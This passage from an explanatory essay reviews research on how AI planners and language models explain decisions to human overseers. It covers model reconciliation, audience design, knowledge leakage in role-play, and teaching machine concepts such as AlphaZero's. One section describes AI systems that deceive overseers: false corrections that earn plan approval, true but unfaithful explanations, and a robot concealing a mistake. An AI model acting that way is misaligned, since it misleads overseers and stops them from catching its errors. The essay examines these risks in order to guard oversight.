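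The experiment can't show how often an ordinary plan patch has this effect. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, its patches also took into account one of the plans the participant might have expected. In the rescue example, that would add the fact that A is blocked and complete the patch.

A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the overseer expects. In the second experiment, plans that were optimal on the participant's own map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16 units. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections, while compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. The robot in the damaged building can't do what the commander expects, because both routes the commander would accept are blocked.

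Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The definition of completeness assumes that people can work out the best plan in their model as well as the planner can, but these participants evidently couldn't, or didn't trust themselves to. Correcting their map wouldn't help. They might need to see the cost of a specific alternative instead.

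### When the overseer's model is unknown

Both experiments gave participants their map, so the researchers knew exactly what the commander's model contained. In practice, the system has to estimate the overseer's model. If it can identify which parts of its estimate are uncertain, it can look for an explanation that works whatever the overseer believes about those parts. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a *conformant* explanation.

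Suppose the robot knows that the commander thinks B is clear but doesn't know what the commander thinks about A or C. The commander could have any of four maps in mind, and in general $k$ uncertain points give $2^k$ maps. The robot can check just two of them. Its plan has to work on the most pessimistic map, with A and C both blocked, and be the best plan on the most optimistic one, with both clear. The robot therefore has to tell the commander that C is clear to meet the first condition and that A is blocked to meet the second.

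The commander may already know some of this. If the robot can assign probabilities to the maps the commander might have, it can calculate an explanation's *robustness*, the total probability of the maps on which it works. If there is an 80% chance that the commander already knows A is blocked, saying only "C is clear" has a robustness of 0.8, and giving both facts raises it to 1. The robot can also ask, "Did you know that A is blocked?", and leave out that correction if the answer is yes. Sreedharan and colleagues call the result a *conditional* explanation. It restores a little of the exchange that Clark and Brennan found in conversation, but only on points that the designers thought to list as uncertain.

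The overseer's questions also provide information about their model. If the commander asks "Why not A?", the system can infer that the commander thinks A is passable. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, includes work that estimates a person's model from the alternative they propose. A specific question can also shorten the answer, because the explanation only has to show that the plan beats that alternative. If the commander asks "Why not B?", "C is clear" is enough, since 8 is less than 10. But the commander may then wonder about A, so this saves effort only if the conversation can continue.

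A third approach learns from other people which facts make a robot's behaviour seem sensible, without representing the person's own model. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) recruited 45 online workers to watch a warehouse robot that took a detour to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. The workers marked which steps made no sense and received one of seven facts about the robot after each run. The researchers used the answers of 38 workers to train a simple model to predict whether a step would make sense to someone who had heard a given set of facts. The model scored 0.935 out of 1 in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training.

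The model also found an explanation shorter than the minimally complete one. Telling people that fragile boxes need inspection was enough, because they inferred that this box was fragile. The formal definition doesn't account for such inferences, since it assumes that people learn only what they are told.

Still, the study's conditions made prediction easier. All the workers read the same instructions and passed a test on them, and the researchers dropped seven people who had found nothing odd in the first run. For the method to work on a real overseer, that person would have to resemble the people in the training data. Some of the score probably also comes from steps that nobody would find puzzling.

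### Inferring the difference with a language model

More recent work uses a language model to infer the difference from the user's question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, designed for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" The language model picks out the object and the action, then compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

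1. If the robot's database has no such object, it tells the user that it doesn't know the object.
2. If the action is already possible, it says so, because there is no real disagreement.
3. If the robot doesn't currently detect the object, it explains that.
4. If the action has an unmet requirement, such as having to hold the bottle before pouring, it names the requirement. Otherwise it explains that it hasn't learned the action.

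The system needs to identify only the one assumption in the question that its own records contradict, which is a much smaller problem than working out the user's whole model.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet requirements 78.8% of the time. When the user insisted that an undetected object was there, the system gave correct advice on finding it, such as how to move the wheelchair for a better view, 78.1% of the time. A model that received the camera image without the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

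Many of the errors on unmet requirements came from unusual names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised the score from 78.8% to 92.4%. The dictionary works because the user already has the concept of a cabinet, but planning methods have no similarly easy fix when the overseer lacks the concept.

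The system used a small open-weight model from mid-2025, so a stronger one might do better. To produce the scores, one of the researchers and the same language model judged whether the robot had named the right difference. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users understand the explanations or find them helpful.

### When the system's model is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the person's model toward the system's, which helps only if the system's model is right. If the robot's sensors had mistaken a shadow in route A for rubble, the robot would give the commander the same explanation, and the commander would come to believe, falsely, that there was rubble in route A.

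Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a person could dispute a correction, and later systems allow this. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that helps a fire commander plan a response. In one example, its plan includes unexpected steps to alert the fire chief. When the commander asks why, RADAR shows two requirements from its model, an alert before sending rescuers and another before sending large engines. The commander accepts the first and rejects the second, and RADAR changes its model and makes a new plan. Users of the wheelchair robot can also object, "But the microwave is open!", and the robot will correct its records.

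A veto protects against errors the overseer can notice. The fire commander knows the rules for sending engines, and the wheelchair user can see the microwave. But the commander outside the damaged building can't see route A and has to rely on the robot's report of the rubble.

### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Whether an explanation is complete depends on the plan and the commander's updated model, which doesn't have to be true. A separate rule keeps the explanation honest by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out that a system without this rule could deceive people.

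Suppose the robot tells the commander that C is clear, which is true, and that A takes 12 minutes, which is false. The updated map shows C at 8 minutes, B at 10 and A at 12. The robot's plan is now optimal in the commander's model, and the commander approves it just as readily as after the true explanation. The two explanations leave the commander with different beliefs, but no one can tell from the approval which beliefs the commander holds. An evaluator could find out by asking which route would be best if someone cleared the rubble from A. Only a commander who heard the true explanation would answer "A".

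An honest robot can get the same undeserved approval. A commander who hears only "C is clear" may trust the robot enough to assume wrongly that C is the shortest route, which also makes the plan look optimal.

A false correction can be more convenient than a true one. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) describe a rescuer whose winding route makes sense only to someone who knows about several piles of rubble. The rescuer could explain the route at once by falsely claiming that one door is blocked. The researchers asked three groups of online workers, 147 people in total, about this and similar cases. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the third imagined misleading a robot.

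Participants were fairly receptive to the lie about the door, particularly when it was told to a robot (about 60% approved). Once they learned that the teammate would find out, only the group with a robot teammate still mostly approved. Across all the scenarios, opinions split into two camps, for and against. Participants were reacting to imagined rescues in which lying helped the team, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would accept from a system they were responsible for supervising.

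Participants were much more comfortable with another explanation, that two parts of the building were not connected on the upper side of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it. The statement was true, but the planner had not used it to choose the route, so it wasn't a faithful explanation. An overseer who took it as the planner's reason would form a false belief about how the planner works.

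Planning researchers' most direct response to false corrections is to keep the rule that every correction must agree with the system's model. Sreedharan and colleagues note that this also makes the search smaller, so a truthful explanation may be easier to compute than a lie. But the rule guarantees only that the system reports its own model, errors included, and an overseer can't tell from an explanation whether the system followed it. Methods that learn from people's reactions don't include the rule automatically. The researchers behind the warehouse study acknowledge that nothing in their method requires the messages to be true, and they note the method's "troubling similarities" to the generation of lies.

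Others ask whether some untruths might be acceptable. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat more healthily. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) contrasts two cases. A robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the answer with a diagram seems to do no harm. A robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old one was dirty is more troubling because it conceals a mistake. The survey leaves open how much untruth people should tolerate.

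Sreedharan and colleagues offer a practical objection to well-meant lies. The system may be wrong about the facts that seemed to justify the lie, and people may judge it more harshly for lying than for an honest mistake. A lie that makes a plan look right also removes the overseer's reason to investigate it. The commander who thinks that A takes 12 minutes has no reason to send anyone to clear it.

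## Fitting an explanation to what the overseer knows

Model reconciliation selects the facts an explanation should contain but doesn't put them into words. Suppose the bank asks a language model to write a sentence or two about each refusal. An analyst who helped build the formula needs only "loans: −9". The loan officer needs to know that this applicant has more loans than average and that each further loan lowers the score.

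This kind of audience design requires knowing about a reader the writer may never have met. Human experts are good at learning about a person through conversation but poor at guessing without it.

### How human experts adjust to novices

Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Only some participants knew the city. Partners recognised each other's level of knowledge almost immediately and adjusted their names and descriptions to suit it. Experts also taught novices some of what they needed to know, which made later references more efficient.

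The reduction in words and turns can be large. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe two partners who needed 54 words and six turns for a figure the first time, but four words and two turns on the sixth trial. They note that Isaacs and Clark found the same pattern.

Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people with different amounts of experience to estimate how long beginners would take to complete a complex task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct the bias didn't help them. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate experience may be the best judges of how novices will perform. The bank could therefore ask a recently trained officer to review the wording before asking an engineer.

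Speakers also overestimate how often they are understood. In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly gave speakers ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either person could have the gun. The speakers tried to convey one meaning and then guessed which meaning the listener had understood. They thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but they had succeeded only 61% of the time. In nearly half of the cases where listeners misunderstood, speakers believed they had been understood. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning didn't systematically overestimate, so trying to convey a meaning seems to add to the speakers' overestimate.

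Experts can give much better advice if they know something about the reader. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2005) studied 80 pairs of computer experts and laypeople who wrote to each other as if through an online helpdesk. They varied what information the expert could see about the layperson's knowledge. Information about the particular person made the advice more effective and the exchange more efficient. It helped because experts could tailor their advice to that person, not because it reminded them to write more clearly in general.

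In a later experiment (2008), the same researchers gave some experts information that overstated or understated the layperson's knowledge. Both errors made the explanations less effective. Laypeople tended to ask what the explanation meant when the expert had overestimated their knowledge, and to ask for information it had left out when the expert had underestimated it. A designer who can see readers' questions could use them to tell whether explanations assume too much or too little knowledge.

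### Characters who know too much

These experts could adapt once they had the right information. A language model might lack that information, or have it and fail to use it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested the second possibility by telling models what a fictional character knew and having them speak as that character.

In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror in a warehouse. The model's input contains the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character speaks. A companion then asks what the mechanics said. The character shouldn't know, but many models have the character mention the mirror or the warehouse.

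To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang gave every scene a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. The measure of leakage, called net use, is the average over many replies of

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

where $I(\text{target})$ is 1 if the reply names something from its own scene's hidden fact and 0 if it doesn't, and $I(\text{foil})$ does the same for the twin's fact. A guess that ignores the hidden fact counts for the target in one scene and for the foil in its twin, so guesses cancel out. If 75% of replies name the right fact and 5% name the twin's, net use is 70 percentage points.

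Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Net use was just as high even in the scenes where models answered correctly. It was still about 50 points when the companion asked only what to do next, not what was said.

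Proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked heavily, at 26 points when the input only listed the character's languages, and this fell to 3 with more reasoning effort. So language models can avoid this problem, but whether they do could depend on details of the input. When Zhang changed the wording and layout of some prompts, net use rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

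The bank's model only has to explain something to a person who lacks knowledge, which is a different task from speaking as that person. The finding matters more for designers who want to test explanations cheaply by having a model play the reader. Suppose they show a simulated loan officer the two entries and ask what the applicant should change. If the formula is anywhere in the model's input, the simulated officer may give the right advice for a reason no real officer would have.

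The remedy is to leave the formula out. In a second set of scenes, Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as someone putting an object away. The average leak across the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters used permitted information as much as before. Asking the model to first list what the character could perceive was less reliable. It reduced the leak by 65% on average, but some models included the hidden facts in the list.

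### Simulated novices and explanations for beginners

Leaving the formula out of the input doesn't remove what the model learned in training, such as how scoring formulas usually work. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared a model's portrayal of a beginner with real beginners, using 630 remarks from ten university students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems in a tutoring program. GPT-4.1 received what a student had just said and had to produce the next remark as a novice would. In another condition, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

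The model's remarks were longer and more coherent than the students'. After a student said only "Two atoms", it set out a multi-step solution to the problem. It also expected too much of the students when it had to estimate the probability that they would get the next step right:

| | Minimal context | Extended context |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the students got right | 36% | 36% |
| Average probability the model gave | 69% | 83% |
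| Share of steps the model marked "correct" when it had to choose | 42% | 56% |

Much of the overestimate disappeared when the model had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", so its size depends on how the question is worded. But with either wording, the model predicted *which* steps a student would get right not much better than chance. The extra context increased the overestimate, possibly because it contained more about how to solve the problem than about what the student didn't know.

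The evidence comes from only ten students in one subject, and Borchers and colleagues deliberately used a short prompt that didn't describe how novices reason. GPT-4.1 is also no longer a leading model. A more detailed prompt or a newer model might do better.

A model can fail in a similar way when it writes *for* a less knowledgeable reader, even though it doesn't have to imitate one. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour, for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Three people then judged which level each explanation suited, without knowing the intended one. For 400 questions, the majority verdict matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most of the explanations seemed to be at high school level, regardless of the intended level.

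For 40 of the questions, the researchers also searched the web for explanations, using sites written for beginners for the lowest level and research papers for the highest. These matched the intended level 79% of the time. The comparison favours people somewhat, since two researchers searched independently and then discussed which explanation to keep, while GPT-4 answered once and was given no examples. The GPT-4 version tested was from 2023. Joshi and colleagues found overlapping reading levels in explanations by three other model families, but those models were small.

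Level of education is also a crude measure of what someone knows. A loan officer with a graduate degree in history may need each feature's contribution explained from the beginning, while one who left school at 18 may have worked with credit scores for decades.

### Why imitating ignorance is hard

A language model starts out by learning to predict text from a vast number of authors. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the ideal result as a mixture of speakers:

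$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is the speaker's state, including their beliefs and goals. The conversation gives clues about who is speaking, and the model continues as such a person might. Developers then train the model further to be a helpful assistant, which gives it one consistent voice. According to Kang and colleagues, the personality in $z$ largely stops depending on the conversation after this training.

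They compared models before and after this further training on five collections of conversations. The earlier versions assigned about the same probability to people's remarks as to their own output, while the assistant versions assigned high probability to their own output and much lower probability to people's remarks. The comparison covered people in general, not beginners specifically, but it suggests why an assistant asked to sound like a beginner still sounds like an assistant.

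The training text may add to the problem. Borchers and colleagues point out that textbooks and worked solutions leave out a learner's hesitations and wrong turns. Zhang offers a similar explanation for the role-play results, since fiction often tells readers things that the characters miss. The open-weight models leaked nearly as much when writing a character's line as the scene's author as they did in role-play, which supports this explanation.

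If telling a model to act ignorant doesn't work, one could try removing some of its knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) did this to a small model's knowledge of Python. They trained it toward plausible wrong answers on selected multiple-choice questions, while trying to preserve its performance on others. On further questions about the selected topics, the original model answered about 85% correctly. The altered model scored about 75% after the mildest treatment and below 50% after the strongest. Retraining it, either on the correct answers or on another model's explanations of its mistakes, restored part of the lost accuracy.

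So training can lower a model's knowledge by degrees, but it's unclear whether the result resembles a human beginner. Song and colleagues didn't compare the altered model's mistakes with those of real students, and they leave a comparison with prompting to future work. A model trained toward wrong answers could easily make errors that no beginner would. A simulated officer would be useful to the bank only if it read "contributed negatively" as "too low" about as often as real officers do.

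### When models explain better than experts

There is also evidence in the other direction. Experts have *tacit knowledge* that they can't easily put into words, and a model may be able to recover some of it from what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to write down the steps behind the experts' replies.

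Cho and colleagues then asked people with no experience of mathematics tutoring to reply to pupils' mistakes. About 90 people received each of four kinds of guidance, and 99 received none. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. The table shows how far the average fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes:

| Guidance the novices received | Gap to the experts |
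|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps drawn from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

With the last kind of guidance, novices scored about as well as the experts. They scored significantly higher on caring than novices who had the experts' own account, but not significantly higher on usefulness. The model's guidance had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the experts' account mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list.

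The experiment shows that a model can find a regularity in experts' behaviour and state it in a form that beginners can follow, which gives it an advantage over experts who suffer from the curse of knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that the model can judge what a particular reader knows, because every novice in a group received the same guidance. The model also needed to see what experts and novices wrote, and without those conversations its guidance was no better than the experts' own.

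The scores also came from a model, and another experiment gives a reason to be careful with such scores. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to explain how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Three models acting as judges rated such explanations above hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. The researchers then taught 144 people the strategy. One group worked from examples and feedback alone, another also received the model-written explanations, and a third received short explanations by human experts.

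The three groups performed about equally well on circuits and on two related problems. An exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt found that the short expert explanations helped with circuits, while the model-written ones made no difference. That result is tentative because it comes from dividing a modest sample after the main test had found no clear difference. Ai and colleagues suspect that the model-written explanations were too complex for the task. The judges didn't penalise this, perhaps because a model that already understands a strategy can't easily judge how much effort the explanation takes to follow.

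### Planning around a listener's beliefs

When a model lacks information about what a reader knows, it has to detect that gap, get the information, and use it to fit the explanation to the reader. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to understand people's behaviour through their beliefs and desires. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use this ability to plan a conversation.

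In the game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the listener may like, dislike or not care about, which makes nine facts in all. The listener doesn't know four of them and at first prefers, say, proposal C. Learning a certain two of the four would lead the listener to choose A, which the persuader wants, but learning all four would lead to B. The persuader therefore has to know what the listener already believes and values. In one condition the persuader could see this information, and in the other they had to ask for it. The listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

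OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see the listener's beliefs and values. When it couldn't, it did no better than chance, which the researchers set at 10%. People won 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they couldn't. They asked about everything the listener knew and valued in about 40% of games, compared with at most 23% for the models.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with the newer model o3, which won 65% of games with the information and 6% without it. When the listener's beliefs were hidden, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, while people revealed 2.5. The model asked questions, but it disclosed facts without much regard to what it had learned.

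This hardly mattered against human listeners. When people played the listener with assigned values, o3 won 51% of the games in which it couldn't see their beliefs, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders won 34%, which wasn't significantly different. Moore and colleagues suggest that human listeners volunteered information and were more cooperative than the program. In another experiment, where listeners used their own values, o3 may also have changed those values.

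This game rewards a persuader for leaving things out, so its aim differs from that of an explanation. Both models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the results show that a model can persuade people without finding out what they know. An overseer who finds a model's explanation convincing therefore can't conclude that it was fitted to their knowledge.

### Choices open to a designer

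**Asking the reader** has the best support. The helpdesk experts gave better advice when they knew what the layperson knew, and o1-preview and o3 did far better when they could see the listener's beliefs. But wrong information made the experts' advice worse, so the reader's answers need to be accurate. Questions about specific points are safer than a general question about expertise, because an officer who describes themselves as experienced with the display may still believe that a negative entry always means "too low". The bank could ask new users what a few sample entries mean and store the answers, which would take each officer a few minutes and only need doing once. Clarifying questions during a conversation can add to these answers.

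**Inferring what the reader knows** saves the reader effort. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023), one model describes a photo and another has to pick it out from six. Each listener model was trained on only one subject, such as food or vehicles. It chose the right photo 83% of the time within that subject and 19% outside it, barely above chance. The speaker used a *simulator*, trained on such a listener's past choices, to predict which photo the listener would pick. If the simulator predicted a mistake, the speaker changed its description. For a listener trained on indoor scenes but not food, it might mention the bookshelves behind a meal.

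This adaptation made the listeners more accurate. It avoids the difficulty of imitating ignorance, because the simulator learns from the behaviour of a listener who lacks the knowledge. But the speaker was given the listener's type, and the listeners were small models. A bank would need records of how officers had interpreted past explanations, and would have to work out which officers resembled one another.

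**Offering several levels** and letting readers choose requires no information about them in advance, but the levels have to differ in the right way, and GPT-4's often didn't. In a second experiment by Joshi and colleagues, people judged whether explanations meant for their own level of education told them something new and connected with what they already knew. They rated GPT-4's about 20% less suitable than those the researchers had collected from the web. Readers also have to recognise which level they need, and the loan officer, who thinks the two entries are clear, would have no reason to open a longer version.

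**Feedback from readers** lets a designer correct wrong guesses, but the form of the feedback matters. Camerer and colleagues told some students the correct answer after each guess, and those students showed no less bias than the others. Hinds's experts also resisted attempts to correct their bias. In conversation, however, people adjust quickly to signs of what their partner does or doesn't know. The tutoring experiment suggests that models can also learn from concrete examples, since GPT-4o wrote much better guidance when it had real replies to work from. The bank could collect the advice that officers give to refused applicants, mark where it contradicts the formula, and use those cases to revise the wording. It would still need to check the new wording with officers who hadn't seen the old one.

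## Explaining concepts the overseer does not have

Careful wording helps overseers who already have the concepts an explanation uses. But a system may rely on a *machine concept*, a distinction for which people have no word or no equivalent idea. The system's designers can then explain its decision using concepts the overseer has, teach the new concept by example, or coin a word for it.

### Human and machine concepts

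The AI researcher Been Kim pictures the concepts people have, $H$, and the concepts a machine has, $M$, as two overlapping sets. Both have the concepts in $H \cap M$, only people have those in $H - M$, and only the machine has those in $M - H$. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give move 37 of a 2016 game of Go as a likely sign of a concept in $M - H$. The program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with the move and went on to win the game against the champion Lee Sedol.

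Human and machine concepts can overlap a lot even when nobody designed them to. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. But Hewitt and colleagues expect most concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model that OpenAI described in 2017. Its activity matched the sentiment of sentences in a standard test collection reasonably well, so the name is reasonable. But the match was only partial, and readers will assume that the unit responds to whatever they would call positive or negative. Writing $\text{sentiment}_M$ instead would remind them that the machine's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has yet worked out.

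Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a neural network that reads applicants' bank statements. Engineers find a unit that is usually active for people with irregular income, and they label it "irregular income". But the unit responds to any incoming payments of uneven size, including transfers from the applicant's own savings. A loan officer who sees this label beside a refusal will ask about the applicant's job. If the applicant has a steady salary and tops up the account from savings, the officer will either suspect a mistake in the data or give useless advice. People already tend to project their own reasons onto an AI, and a familiar label makes this more likely.

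### Explaining with the overseer's own concepts

The officer does know what a transfer from savings is, so an explanation could use that concept instead of the network's own. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed a method for doing this with systems that plan a sequence of actions. They call the problem *vocabulary mismatch*, meaning that the system's internal model isn't expressed in terms its user knows. Like model reconciliation, their method gives people the facts that make a decision look right, but it first has to find those facts in the user's vocabulary.

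One of their test cases is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. The system's plan has a cost of 20. The user asks why the character doesn't simply walk left, through the skull. The method answers in four steps:

1. The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". For each one, a classifier learns from examples to recognise when it applies to the system's internal state. The opposite of each concept, such as "no skull on the left", goes on the list too.
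2. The program finds the point where the user's alternative fails and notes every concept that doesn't apply there. Any of these could be the missing requirement.
3. It tries the failed action in many similar situations. Whenever the action works, the program rules out every candidate that doesn't apply in that situation, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. It gives a surviving candidate as the explanation: moving left requires that there is no skull on the left. If no candidate survives, it reports that the user's concepts can't explain the failure.

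The user might also ask why the character doesn't attack the skull, an action the researchers added to the game. Attacking would work but cost too much. To explain this, the program looks for the lowest cost an action can have when certain concepts apply. It can then tell the user that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

A candidate can survive by luck, so the method also estimates the probability that the explanation is right. Suppose the action worked in $n$ situations and the candidate applied in all of them. If the candidate is a real requirement, this was bound to happen. If it is irrelevant and applies in a share $p$ of all situations, the chance was $p^n$. Leaving aside classifier errors, which the full method allows for, the evidence multiplies the odds that the candidate is a requirement by

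$$\frac{1}{p^n}$$

Five successes multiply the odds by 32 if a concept applies half of the time, but even a hundred multiply them by less than 3 if it applies 99% of the time. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' Montezuma questions, the right answer was such a common concept that its estimated probability reached only 0.51, although the program had ruled out every other candidate.

The warning in step 4 tells the designer that the overseer needs a new concept, but it appears only when no candidate survives. Suppose a door opens only when a switch is on, and a lamp lights up whenever the switch is on. If the user listed "lamp is lit" but not "switch is on", the lamp would pass every test. The program would then tell the user that the door needs the lamp, an explanation that fits every situation it tried but is wrong about the cause. A high probability would not rule out this error, because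 the lamp is compared with coincidence and not with concepts missing from the list.

Sreedharan and colleagues found the right explanation in every case they tried, using Montezuma's Revenge and versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For Sokoban, students unfamiliar with the research played the game and then supplied the concepts. Six students came up with 25 concepts for one version, and seven came up with 38 for another. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose the concepts themselves. These are small games with visible rules, so the results don't show how often overseers of a more complex system would list the concept they need.

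In the first of two user studies, students compared these explanations with shorter ones. Nineteen of 20 preferred being told which requirement was missing over being told only which action had failed. Sixteen of 20 preferred the explanation of costs over a list of what each step cost.

The second study measured how quickly students finished a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they tried a forbidden action, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 students who saw explanations in words finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who saw a saliency map took 134 seconds, although the map always highlighted the area with the switch. Some advantage was expected because the verbal explanation came close to telling players what to do. Still, both explanations drew players' attention to the right place, and knowing where to look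 was much less useful than knowing what was wrong there.

### Teaching the concept by example

When the overseer lacks a necessary concept, the system's designers can try to teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with some of the world's best chess players.

They first had to find concepts without knowing what to look for. Before each move, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept lies behind this preference and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. They searched for a direction with few non-zero entries that satisfies

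$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step $t$. Here $z_t^+$ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ is its activity in a worse one. In other words, the concept is at least as present in the line AlphaZero chose as in the line it rejected. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

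This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They collected positions in which a concept explained AlphaZero's choice. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. For a useful concept, this training should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
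- **Novelty.** They tested how well each direction could be reconstructed from the network's activity during top-level human games, and how well from its activity during AlphaZero's own games. They kept concepts that AlphaZero's games always reconstructed better, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

"Novel" therefore means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A grandmaster might already have had the idea but seldom used it.

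Four grandmasters took part. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

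| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero would first use the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the defence of the opposing king, then retreat it to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for less valuable pieces and still stand better. Without the weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the four later ones.

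Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often uses ideas people know but gives them different priorities. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another. The scores may therefore understate what the grandmasters learned, or they may have recognised the idea without trusting it enough to play it.

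The largest uncertainty comes from the lack of a human control group. The comparison with random positions involved only the AI student. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they learned to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The results can't show whether it happened, because only four players took part and each studied different concepts. They also provide little evidence about less expert overseers, because the researchers chose world champions as the people most likely to grasp the new ideas.

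Evidence from Go makes the general idea more plausible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies.

### Judging a concept from examples

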